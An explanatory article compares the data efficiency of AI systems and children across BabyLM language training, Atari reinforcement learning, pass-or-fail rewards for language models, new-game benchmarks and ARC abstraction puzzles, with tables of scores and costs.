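A formula fitted to billions of tokens is little help in predicting what a model could learn from the amount of language a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests this directly. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with a child's input over the first two to five years, and 100 million with the input up to about age 12.

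The BabyLM organizers supply a collection of text, though entrants may use other text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the larger version: 28 million words from transcripts of talk with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, and the rest from a simplified Wikipedia and recorded dialogue. Since 2025 the rules have limited models to about ten passes over their text. In 2024, models that made more passes tended to score higher, and the organizers thought it implausible that a child relives every sentence hundreds of times. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes is too many, since an infant hears each sentence once. The organizers defend repeated passes on the grounds that people can go back over what they remember, but nobody knows how many passes this is equivalent to.

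The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, individual people score close to 90%, and the pooled judgment of several people scores 96%.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round in 2023, put the top model about 3% short of human performance and predicted human-level results within a few years, but models have not reached that level yet. The best scores in Bazin and colleagues' review come from GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round. It scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million, so ten times more data raised its score by five points. The gap between models and people is much wider on harder constructions.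 A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of the grammar that figures in Chomsky's argument, and models hardly beat chance at forming questions after training on either 10 million or 50 million words. By about age five, children process syntax much as adults do.

A loophole in the word limit also helped GPT-BERT's scores. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that another language model wrote. Those words count toward the limit, but the enormous collection that the other model was trained on does not. The 2026 rules still let entrants use text and feedback from approved outside models on similar terms. The practice is not unreasonable, since a child also learns from adults who have read far more than the child has, but it makes the 100-million-word limit less strict than it looks.

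By September 2026 an AI system was leading the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University, designed, trained and tested a series of models. Its best scored 42.25 on an average of nine measures, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. When a passage says that somebody moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often predict the next word from its neighbors without learning to keep track of the key. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby words in training, so that the model had to rely on earlier ones. Its second generation of models, which used this method, gained only 0.23 points over the first.

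Knowledge of the world is where small models do worst. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives these scores for one of its models, which trained on 100 million words:

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50 | 78.2 |
| COMPS | Carry a property over to a new concept | 50 | 57.8 |
| EWoK | Use context and elementary world knowledge | 50 | 55.4 |
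| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Entity tracking | Say what is where after several moves | 20 | 22.3 |

A 12-year-old who has encountered the same number of words can say where the key is. Sight and touch may explain much of this difference, since a child has watched thousands of things go into boxes. BabyLM has so far produced no support for this idea. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the entries that trained on images with text beat the organizers' baselines. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a box. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the image features they supplied may have held entrants back.

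### Fixed data and ample computing power

A BabyLM model differs from a child in another way: it does very little computing per word. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. Thirteen years at that rate comes to about 4 × 10^23 operations, several hundred thousand times what it takes to train a typical 100-million-word entry. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that a child may get more out of each word partly by doing more with it. (Brains do this cheaply. Popescu-Belis gives a brain less than one kilowatt-hour a day, which over 13 years is under 5 megawatt-hours, while the energy for training a large model runs to gigawatt-hours.)

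Developers have their own reason to use more computation to make up for limited data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They asked how well a model could perform if it were trained on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing power.

Going over the text repeatedly with a bigger network helps only up to a point. After too many passes, a model starts to overfit, which means it fits accidents of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Increasing the model's size eventually had the same effect. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

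The first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step of training, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models again performed better, and Kim and colleagues projected a loss of 3.43 for a model with an unlimited number of weights, compared with 3.75 for the best model with ordinary settings.

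Next they trained several networks separately on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. A likely reason, from earlier theoretical work, is that many patterns in the data can each support the same prediction, and a network tends to learn just one of them, which varies with its random start. Combining large networks with large ensembles lowered the projected loss to 3.17.

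A small reduction in loss has the same effect as a large increase in data, because the data penalty shrinks slowly as data is added. With an exponent of about 0.235, cutting the penalty by a third has the same effect as collecting more than five times as much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that their full method is equivalent to having 5.17 times as much data, but that figure depends on extending fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large networks. The best ensemble they trained, five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

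Running many networks takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also had an ensemble of eight generate text and trained one small network on a mixture of that text and the original. The small network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, when a single network generated the text, a new network of the same size and design trained in the same way outperformed it. Generated text contains no new facts about the world, so the gain must come from learning more from the original text.

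In a test closer to commercial practice, Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of math problems, slightly more than the 39.2% that the standard method reached with 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving came from simpler changes, such as smaller batches and repeated passes, which the standard method could adopt too.

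Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the two text-only BabyLM tracks of 2025. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) tests running a small set of layers repeatedly instead of using a larger network. Its 12-million-weight model scored 71.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, compared with 65.2% for a 124-million-weight baseline, but its overall average was lower than the baseline's.

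All these methods still train models to predict tokens. Korchinski and colleagues argue that this task may be the main source of waste. They studied an artificial language in which every sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. Each symbol expands into a short string of lower-level symbols by one of *m* rules, and after *L* rounds the result is a string of visible tokens. To learn the language, a learner has to discover which strings are interchangeable because they come from the same hidden symbol. It can identify these strings because they appear in the same surroundings.

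For a learner that predicts tokens, this clue is faint at the higher levels. Several choices of rule separate a high-level symbol from a visible token, and each multiplies the number of samples needed by *m*. The total grows as *v*·*m*^(*L*+1), where *v* is the number of symbols at each level. By contrast, a learner that predicts latent representations groups the lowest strings into hidden symbols, treats those symbols as its new data, and predicts them from one another. Every level is then about as easy to learn as the first, and Korchinski and colleagues proved that roughly *v*·*m*^3 samples are enough however many levels the language has. Their experiments with a clustering program and a neural network gave exponents of 3.1 and 2.9, close to the predicted 3.

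With ten rules per symbol and seven levels, the saving would be a factor of 100,000. This equals the gap between a child and a large model only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here, but it shows that a change of learning method could in principle close a gap of this size. The proof assumes that every sentence has the same tree shape and that each string has only one possible parent, and ordinary language constantly violates both assumptions. In Kim and colleagues' pretraining experiments on real text, the measured savings are below a factor of ten, which would still leave a ratio of more than 10,000 to 1.

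### Which tasks should pay for pretraining

If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens learns an office's filing system from three examples in its prompt, how much data it needed depends on whether we count its training data.

A model learns thousands of things from the same pretraining, and a person also learns many things from the same words, so it seems fairer to divide the data among tasks for both than to count all of it against each task. If a model's 10^13 tokens were spread evenly over 10 million tasks, each task would account for a million tokens. But someone who has taken in 10^8 words also used them to learn cooking, arithmetic and the rules of football. The model matches the person's data per task only if it can learn 100,000 times as many tasks. Models cover more subjects than any individual does, but nobody has a way of counting tasks that would establish such a figure.

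When comparing costs, it is clearly right to spread a model's training over all its copies. Developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies, while each person has to be raised and taught separately.

Questions about learning ability need a different rule. For each task, Chollet's measure counts only the relevant part of what the system already knew. It would count a lot for translating from French, because pretraining supplied nearly everything the model needs, and little for using an unusual filing system. This seems the fairest method, though nobody can yet calculate these amounts for a commercial model whose training text is secret.

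Even for the filing system, some pretraining data would still count, because models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt during pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries by prompting but decided against it, because models trained on so little data could not learn reliably that way. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered. A model that learns a filing system from three examples relies on that earlier training, as it does for every other task it learns from a prompt. Programs that learn a single game from scratch have no earlier training to divide among tasks, so an examiner can count all their experience from the first move.

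## Learning by trial and error in games

The best-known program that learns video games from scratch is DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015. It trained on about 200 million frames of each Atari game, equal to 39 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. Its scores were compared with those of a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours.

### How reward becomes skill

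DQN plays by estimating a quantity called Q. For a given screen and action, Q is the total reward the player can expect from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. Once the estimates are good, playing well only means choosing the action with the highest Q. The program improves each estimate by comparing it with what it finds one move later:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

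Here s is the screen, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next screen. The maximum is over the actions available at s′, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Training moves Q(s, a) slightly toward the target.

Suppose a good shot in Pong wins a point 50 moves later. At first, only the estimate for the last move before the point rises. The estimate for the move before that can rise only afterward, and so on back to the shot. Until then, the targets for earlier moves rest on estimates that are little better than guesses. In games where points are rare, a beginner moving at random may never earn one, so there is no reward to pass back to earlier moves. The network also has to learn to recognize balls and paddles, and the reward gives it little information for doing so. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that the reward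 is a single number and often zero.

Stronger programs needed even more practice. Agent57 was the first to beat the human standard on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, but *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* reports that it trained on nearly 80 billion frames, or 42 years of play. MEME, a later agent, cut that to about 400 million frames. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 21 million games in training. Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

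### Two hours of play

In 2020 researchers introduced Atari 100k, a test with 26 games that limits a program to 100,000 moves per game (400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play). Scores use the scale that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes for DQN, where random play scores 0% and a professional human tester scores 100%. An early method, SimPLe, had a median score of 14%.

EfficientZero, built by Ye and colleagues, was the first program to pass the human standard on average. It learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. One network turns the screen into a compact internal description, and another predicts how a move will change that description and what reward will follow. Before each move, the program tries out sequences of moves in this model, searching the promising ones most. The search results then become training targets for the network that proposes moves.

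Earlier programs had planned in this way, but they learned their models almost entirely from rewards. EfficientZero also compares its predicted description of the next screen with a description of the actual one. That gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from after every move, even when the reward is zero. It also predicts the total reward over several moves, because it is easier to predict that a ball will get past the paddle than to predict the exact frame when it will. Its median score was 109% and its mean 194%, compared with 96% and 220% for DQN, which used 500 times as much data.

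*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced the next advance, an agent called BBF that learns more from past play and does not plan. Like DQN, BBF stores its moves and trains on random samples of them, but DQN updated its network once every four moves and BBF updates eight times per move. Each update uses 32 stored moves, so BBF trains on a typical move about 250 times. This much repetition makes a network overfit its early experience, so BBF periodically resets its last layers to random values, moves the earlier layers halfway toward random values, and relearns from the stored moves. With these resets and other changes, a larger network improved performance, whereas enlarging an earlier agent's network had made its performance collapse. BBF also predicts its own internal descriptions of future screens, and its scores fell substantially when Schwarzer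 and colleagues removed this part.

"Human-level" here describes an average. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), BBF's mean score over the middle half of results was 104.5%, but its median was 92% and it beat the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. The 26 games also need little exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the 29 other Atari games they tried were much harder, though BBF still roughly matched DQN on them with one five-hundredth of the data.

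Progress on the test has since been slower. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, from 2024, as the record holder. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox averaged the estimates of five BBF networks and raised the score from 84% to 96%, with fewer updates per move than BBF's best version uses. A single network of about the same total size scored 72%. The ensemble took eight times as much computation as one BBF network. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reached 110% with one model for all the games, slightly below the 114% of an earlier method. Some researchers still use DQN's budget of 200 million frames per game, as in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

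These programs use more computation so that they need less experience. BBF needs ten hours on half of a data-center graphics chip to learn from two hours of play. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), reproducing another agent, DIAMOND, took about six days per game on one graphics card. This is reasonable where trying things is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics. But the human tester didn't need 250 passes over each moment, and probably already knew a good deal before starting to play.

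### What players know beforehand

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They had people play a simple game or versions of it that disguised different visual cues, for example by replacing recognizable things with plain blocks of color. The disguises changed how the game looked but not how to win it. People took about 2 minutes to finish the original and over 20 minutes to finish the hardest versions. General expectations, such as that objects are important and that similar-looking things behave alike, mattered a great deal.

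In this game, prior knowledge made people up to ten times faster. The experiment can't show that the rest of their speed came from learning ability alone, because however the game was disguised, they still knew that buttons make something move, that games have goals, and that it helps to change one thing at a time.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that starts with expectations of this kind. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects, some of them agents with goals, and that rules govern what happens when objects touch. It assigns each possible rule a probability, which it updates as it plays. It explores by trying contacts between objects when it can't yet predict the result, and it plans by simulating the game using its current theory of the rules. Across 90 simple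 video games, it learned roughly as efficiently as people, within minutes of play.

EMPA shows that a learner with suitable priors needs very little experience. But its designers gave it more than infants' notions of objects and agents. Its possible hypotheses were written in the same rule language as the games, so they always included the right theory. GPS had similar help from the programmer who chose its terms and operators.

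*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared EMPA, 32 adults, two conventional reinforcement learners and eight language models on games of this type. The language models received each screen as text, with color names in place of labels like "key", and their weights stayed fixed. The distance in the table compares the number of moves each learner needed for its first win on a level with the number people needed, and zero would be a perfect match.

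| Learner | Levels solved | Distance from people | Median moves per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 0 | 32 |
| EMPA | 64% | 0.49 | 34 |
| Eight language models | 11–65% | 0.28–0.65 | 45–88 |
| EfficientZero V2 | not given | 3.22 | 40 |
| A DQN variant | 28% | 3.07 | 189 |

The language models first won about as quickly as people did without EMPA's list of possible rules, although their prompt described grid games in general and hinted at how to discover rules. They had apparently learned from pretraining much of what EMPA's designers wrote by hand. But they made less effective use of a first win than people did. Some repeated the whole winning route, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

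DeepMind's AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned to adapt quickly by training on a vast range of tasks in simulated 3D rooms, where hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. AdA had several trials at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so training rewarded it for experimenting first and then using the results. A curriculum kept it on tasks at the edge of its ability. On new tasks of the same general kind, with its weights fixed, AdA improved over a few trials about as quickly as people. Its network had up to 265 million weights, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that reaching that size required first transferring skill from smaller networks.

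AdA's priors are hard to separate from its learning ability because it learned how to learn through an enormous amount of practice. The new tasks also came from the same generator as the ones it had practiced on, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would learn in a world with other kinds of rules.

### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a reward even less informative than an Atari score. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a setup in which the model writes a complete solution and a checker assigns a reward only to the last token, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

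The information in such a reward depends on how uncertain the result was. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average information per attempt, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, when passing and failing are equally likely. An attempt that nearly always succeeds is as uninformative as one that nearly always fails. The limit doesn't depend on the attempt's length, so a solution of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, a model with a loss of 2 receives about 2.9 bits per token, or about 29,000 bits from the same length of text. Much of that is accidental detail that no model needs, so the difference in useful information is smaller, but still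 large.

On a four-digit lock, each wrong code rules out just one of 10,000 possibilities. If the lock clicked at every correct digit, 40 tries would always be enough. A long proof or program is like the lock without clicks, because a failure doesn't show which step was wrong.

An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, fits this limit. They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well when it adjusted only an add-on of about 3 million numbers as when it adjusted all 8 billion of the model's weights. By their count, 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, which the add-on could easily hold.

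The limit applies only to the reward. A model that runs its own code also gets error messages, which it can use within the attempt. And a few bits of reward can have a large effect on a model that has already learned a lot, since they may only need to make one of its existing behaviors more common. This is probably why reinforcement learning improves pretrained models so much, even though it would be a hopeless way to teach a model English from scratch.

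One remedy is to choose problems of suitable difficulty. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and training favors those that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the computation is wasted. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens to 92% of groups of eight. *Frontier Learning* (2026) concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's current ability. It had the best average results on a number puzzle, decimal arithmetic and the box-pushing game Sokoban, although on Sokoban the largest gain was on easier levels that the model had not quite mastered.

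Another remedy is to reward individual steps. This is easy when a program can check each step. In the route-finding task of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), for example, the model loses a point for moving between two places that no road connects. In mathematics it is often hard to tell whether half a solution is on the right track, and *RAPID* (2025) gives this as a reason for rewarding only the final answer. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) judges partial solutions more accurately by showing the judging model other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards. A sudden fall in the predicted chance of success then points to the likely mistake.

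Better exploration can also make each answer from a human rater more informative. A rater who picks the better of two responses provides at most one bit of information. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained several estimators of what raters prefer and used the uncertainty in the estimates to decide which pairs of responses to compare. They also updated the model continually, so that new comparisons concerned its current behavior. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model did as well as one trained by a standard method with 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but the tenfold reduction is more reliable. Another language model made the choices throughout, instead of human raters, and the result applies to learning preferences, not to solving problems with a pass-or-fail check.

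### New games and chosen goals

Recent tests give language models games they were not trained on, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. Two other sets of games have produced quite different results. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model remake 100 popular phone and computer games, with people correcting its work. They then had 106 people play ten games for two minutes each. Seven AI models got the same amount of game time, with a pause every second to let them think. The best model, from the GPT-5.2 generation, scored 8.5% of the human median.

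That figure is a geometric mean, which gives low scores heavy weight. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and each of those counted as 1%. A model that scored 1% on a third of the games and 25% on the rest would average 8.5%. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. Slow reactions explain little of this, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games as on the others. But people may have played similar games before, so their scores from two minutes of play may reflect earlier experience as well as learning.

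In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage with 20 new text games whose rules are often absurd. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Players had five or ten rounds to work out the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 over all its rounds, against 53.5 for the top human scorer, but that person scored higher in their best rounds (84.3 against 80.1) and improved faster from round to round. Since the human figures come from the best players, a typical person would presumably do worse than the model. Newer models and the absence of images could both help explain why AI did so much better here than in *AI GameStore*.

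Li and colleagues also found that the best human players tried more varied actions and repeated themselves less, while models often settled for a strategy that partly worked. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game in which players choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players then took a surprise test on all six recipes. The 175 people tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. They guessed correctly 40% of the time during the rounds and 64% of the time on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the rounds, but their scores dropped sharply on the test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew.

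Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception: it explored more like people did and was nearly perfect on the test. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking it to think step by step narrowed its drop somewhat, so the habit may not be a lasting feature of language models. The habit is also reasonable if the aim is to brew as many potions as possible. But most people used their free choices to learn, even though nobody had told them about the test or paid them to prepare for it. A learner that keeps choosing a goal it can already reach gains almost no information from each success.

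## Working out a rule from a few examples

Chollet's ARC puzzles give the solver all the evidence at the start, unlike a new game, where the player has to act to gather it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow one unstated rule, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best program of 2020 solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks in the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and by November 2026 the best model solved more than 95% of that one too.

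### An ARC puzzle in words

Each task has at least two example pairs and usually about three, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Random guessing will almost never work, because even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways.

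An invented puzzle has three example pairs of grids. Each input has several blue shapes on a black background, and in each output one of the shapes has turned red. In the first pair, the red shape is the largest and also the farthest to the left. In the second, it is again the largest but is on the right, so position doesn't matter. In the third, it is the smallest of four, so size doesn't matter either. The solver has to look for another shared feature, and finds that all three red shapes are closed rings with black cells inside. The test grid contains a large C, open on one side, and a small hollow square. The answer is the same grid with the square in red.

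People see such shapes at a glance as objects with an inside and an outside, which is part of the core knowledge that ARC assumes. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, perhaps 0 for black and 1 for blue, and has to work out which cells touch.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. The 100% it reports for humans is therefore the combined result of a panel. It reports that the average tester scored about 60%, at a cost of $17 a task.

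The Foundation keeps two groups of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks hidden. It uses the semi-private group to rank entries during a contest and to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to other companies' servers. It gives the private group only to programs that run offline.

### Searching for a program

The best entries in the first public contest, in 2020, were mostly program-search systems, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A programmer writes a library of small operations on grids, such as reflecting a grid or cropping it to its largest object. The computer tries single operations, then chains of two, then longer chains. It keeps any chain that turns every example input into its output, and runs that chain on the test grid. Johan Sokrates Wind won with a score of about 20%, and ARC Prize later put the cost of running his program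 at 13 cents a task.

The number of chains soon becomes unmanageable. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five. The search also can't use an operation that nobody wrote. The ring puzzle is easy if the library includes "select the object with a hole", but otherwise the search probably can't solve it. GPS depended on its programmer in the same way.

Even so, the 2020 entries between them solved 49% of the hidden tasks in a test of fluid intelligence, though few people would call those programs intelligent. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to resist brute force, and Wind's program scored below 2% on it.

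*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) returned to this approach with AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle, which favors short programs that leave few errors. An evolutionary search generates candidate programs, and hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide it toward promising ones. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per task. The third-place entry in the 2025 contest scored about the same at thousands of times the cost, but the contest used private tasks, while AlexNot's makers could look at the public ones.

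### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training adjusts a neural network's weights separately for each puzzle. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, first trained a language model to read grids as text and write the output grid. If a new puzzle has three example pairs, their software hides the output of one pair and trains the model to predict it from the other two, then repeats this with each of the others. It creates more exercises by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colors, which usually leaves the rule intact.

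The model then proposes several answers, and the software rotates or recolors the puzzle to check how probable each answer remains. An answer that follows from the real rule should stay probable in every version, while a lucky guess often won't. Suppose grid A has a probability of 0.6 in one version and 0.01 in another, while grid B has 0.3 in both. The software multiplies each grid's probabilities, getting 0.006 for A and 0.09 for B, and chooses B.

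ARC Prize (2024) gives 33% as the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks before the 2024 contest. In that contest, a team called the ARChitects scored 53.5%, at about 25 cents a task. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but could not win because it chose not to publish its code. However, a few examples can adjust skills a network already has much more easily than they can teach it a new one. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whose rules are more complex.

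NVARC, the 2025 winner, reached 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents per task, by adding a great deal of practice beforehand on new puzzles. The team generated these with language models, by breaking existing puzzles into concepts and recombining them. According to NVIDIA, where the team worked, the final models then needed only to recognize and adapt patterns. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) measured how much the work at test time added. NVARC's released model averaged 29% on the semi-private tasks with its full procedure, and 10% in a run without test-time training or a search for answers. Case and Danger got 31.53% by combining AlexNot with NVARC, so the symbolic program may have contributed only two or three points.

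### Reasoning before answering

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 when it answered directly. That December, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which generated long chains of reasoning before answering. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times the computing power. ARC Prize initially estimated that six attempts cost about $20 a task and later raised its estimate to $200. At those rates, 1,024 attempts would have cost between $3,400 and $34,000 a task. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize estimated that it would score 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

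A reasoning model can work on the ring puzzle by trying out one rule after another in words, much as a person does. The amount of reasoning varies widely. In an example from ARC Prize (2025), two versions of Google's Gemini 3 solved the same puzzle, one with 96 tokens of reasoning and the other with 138,000.

Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. It scored 1.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with reasoning turned off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at very high effort, which cost 45 cents a task. The model's weights were the same each time, so nearly all of the 42.4% depended on work the model did after receiving the puzzle.

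Training a model on correct answers is a poor substitute for having it work out the rules. When Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen on 37,201 puzzles and their answers, without any reasoning, it scored 2.08%. They also tried adding explanations written by a person or model that already knew the rules. Qwen began imitating these explanations. In 149 of 172 attempts, it opened with "Solution summary." and immediately stated a rule, and none of those attempts was correct. The explanations probably failed to help because they left out the mistakes a solver has to make and correct, though that training set also differed from the others in other ways.

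Reasoning models usually fail when they run out of tokens. Qwen reached its limit of 64,000 tokens in about half its attempts, and only 8% of the answers it then had to give were right. When it finished before the limit, 42% to 86% of its answers were right, depending on the length of the response. Some of this difference arises because hard puzzles take longer.

Commercial models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. The best one ARC Prize had verified by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, and at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

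### Writing, testing and revising programs

A language model can also write the programs that earlier systems had to find by brute force. It writes a program for the rule from the examples. Software then runs the program on the example inputs and sends any errors back to the model for revision. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and consider it the main theme of 2025. The model can write its own operations, so it doesn't need a fixed library, and the examples provide an exact check on the program before the model gives an answer.

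Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system used GPT-4o to sample thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. Trelis explains in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the system's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further gain of the same size multiplied the cost. Jeremy Berman's system instead generated new programs from the best earlier ones. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the system's 2025 switch from Python to English instructions. English suits rules such as "complete the pattern behind the gray square", which are easy to say but awkward to program, but a second model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes. The ARC-AGI-1 costs in the table are from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around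 Gemini 3 Pro.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 50% | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 (Python) | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | about $29 |
| Berman, 2025 (English) | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's loop added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Berman's second system used a newer model as well as a new method, so its higher score can't be attributed entirely to the switch to English.

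A program can be checked exactly against the examples, but it can pass them all and still have the wrong rule. If the ring puzzle had only its first two pairs, a program that recolors the largest shape would pass both and then fail on the test grid. Nguyen and Trinh found that of 98 programs that reproduced every example in a puzzle, 76 (78%) were also right on the test grid. In a later run the figure was 73%. Passing every example was therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a program had captured the rule.

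### The offline contest of 2026

Most of those systems call commercial models over the internet, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* forbids. The competition also requires published code and sets a target of 85% on the private tasks. Each entry has up to twelve hours on four modest graphics chips (Nvidia L4s) to solve all 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes a task. In 2025, that computing cost about 20 cents a task.

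On December 4, 2026, the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. All the winning systems run offline, and their code is public.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) explains how another entry scored 87.22% on the semi-private tasks. Several copies of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, each writing and testing programs. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. One of the selected entries also used weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning on records of earlier attempts.

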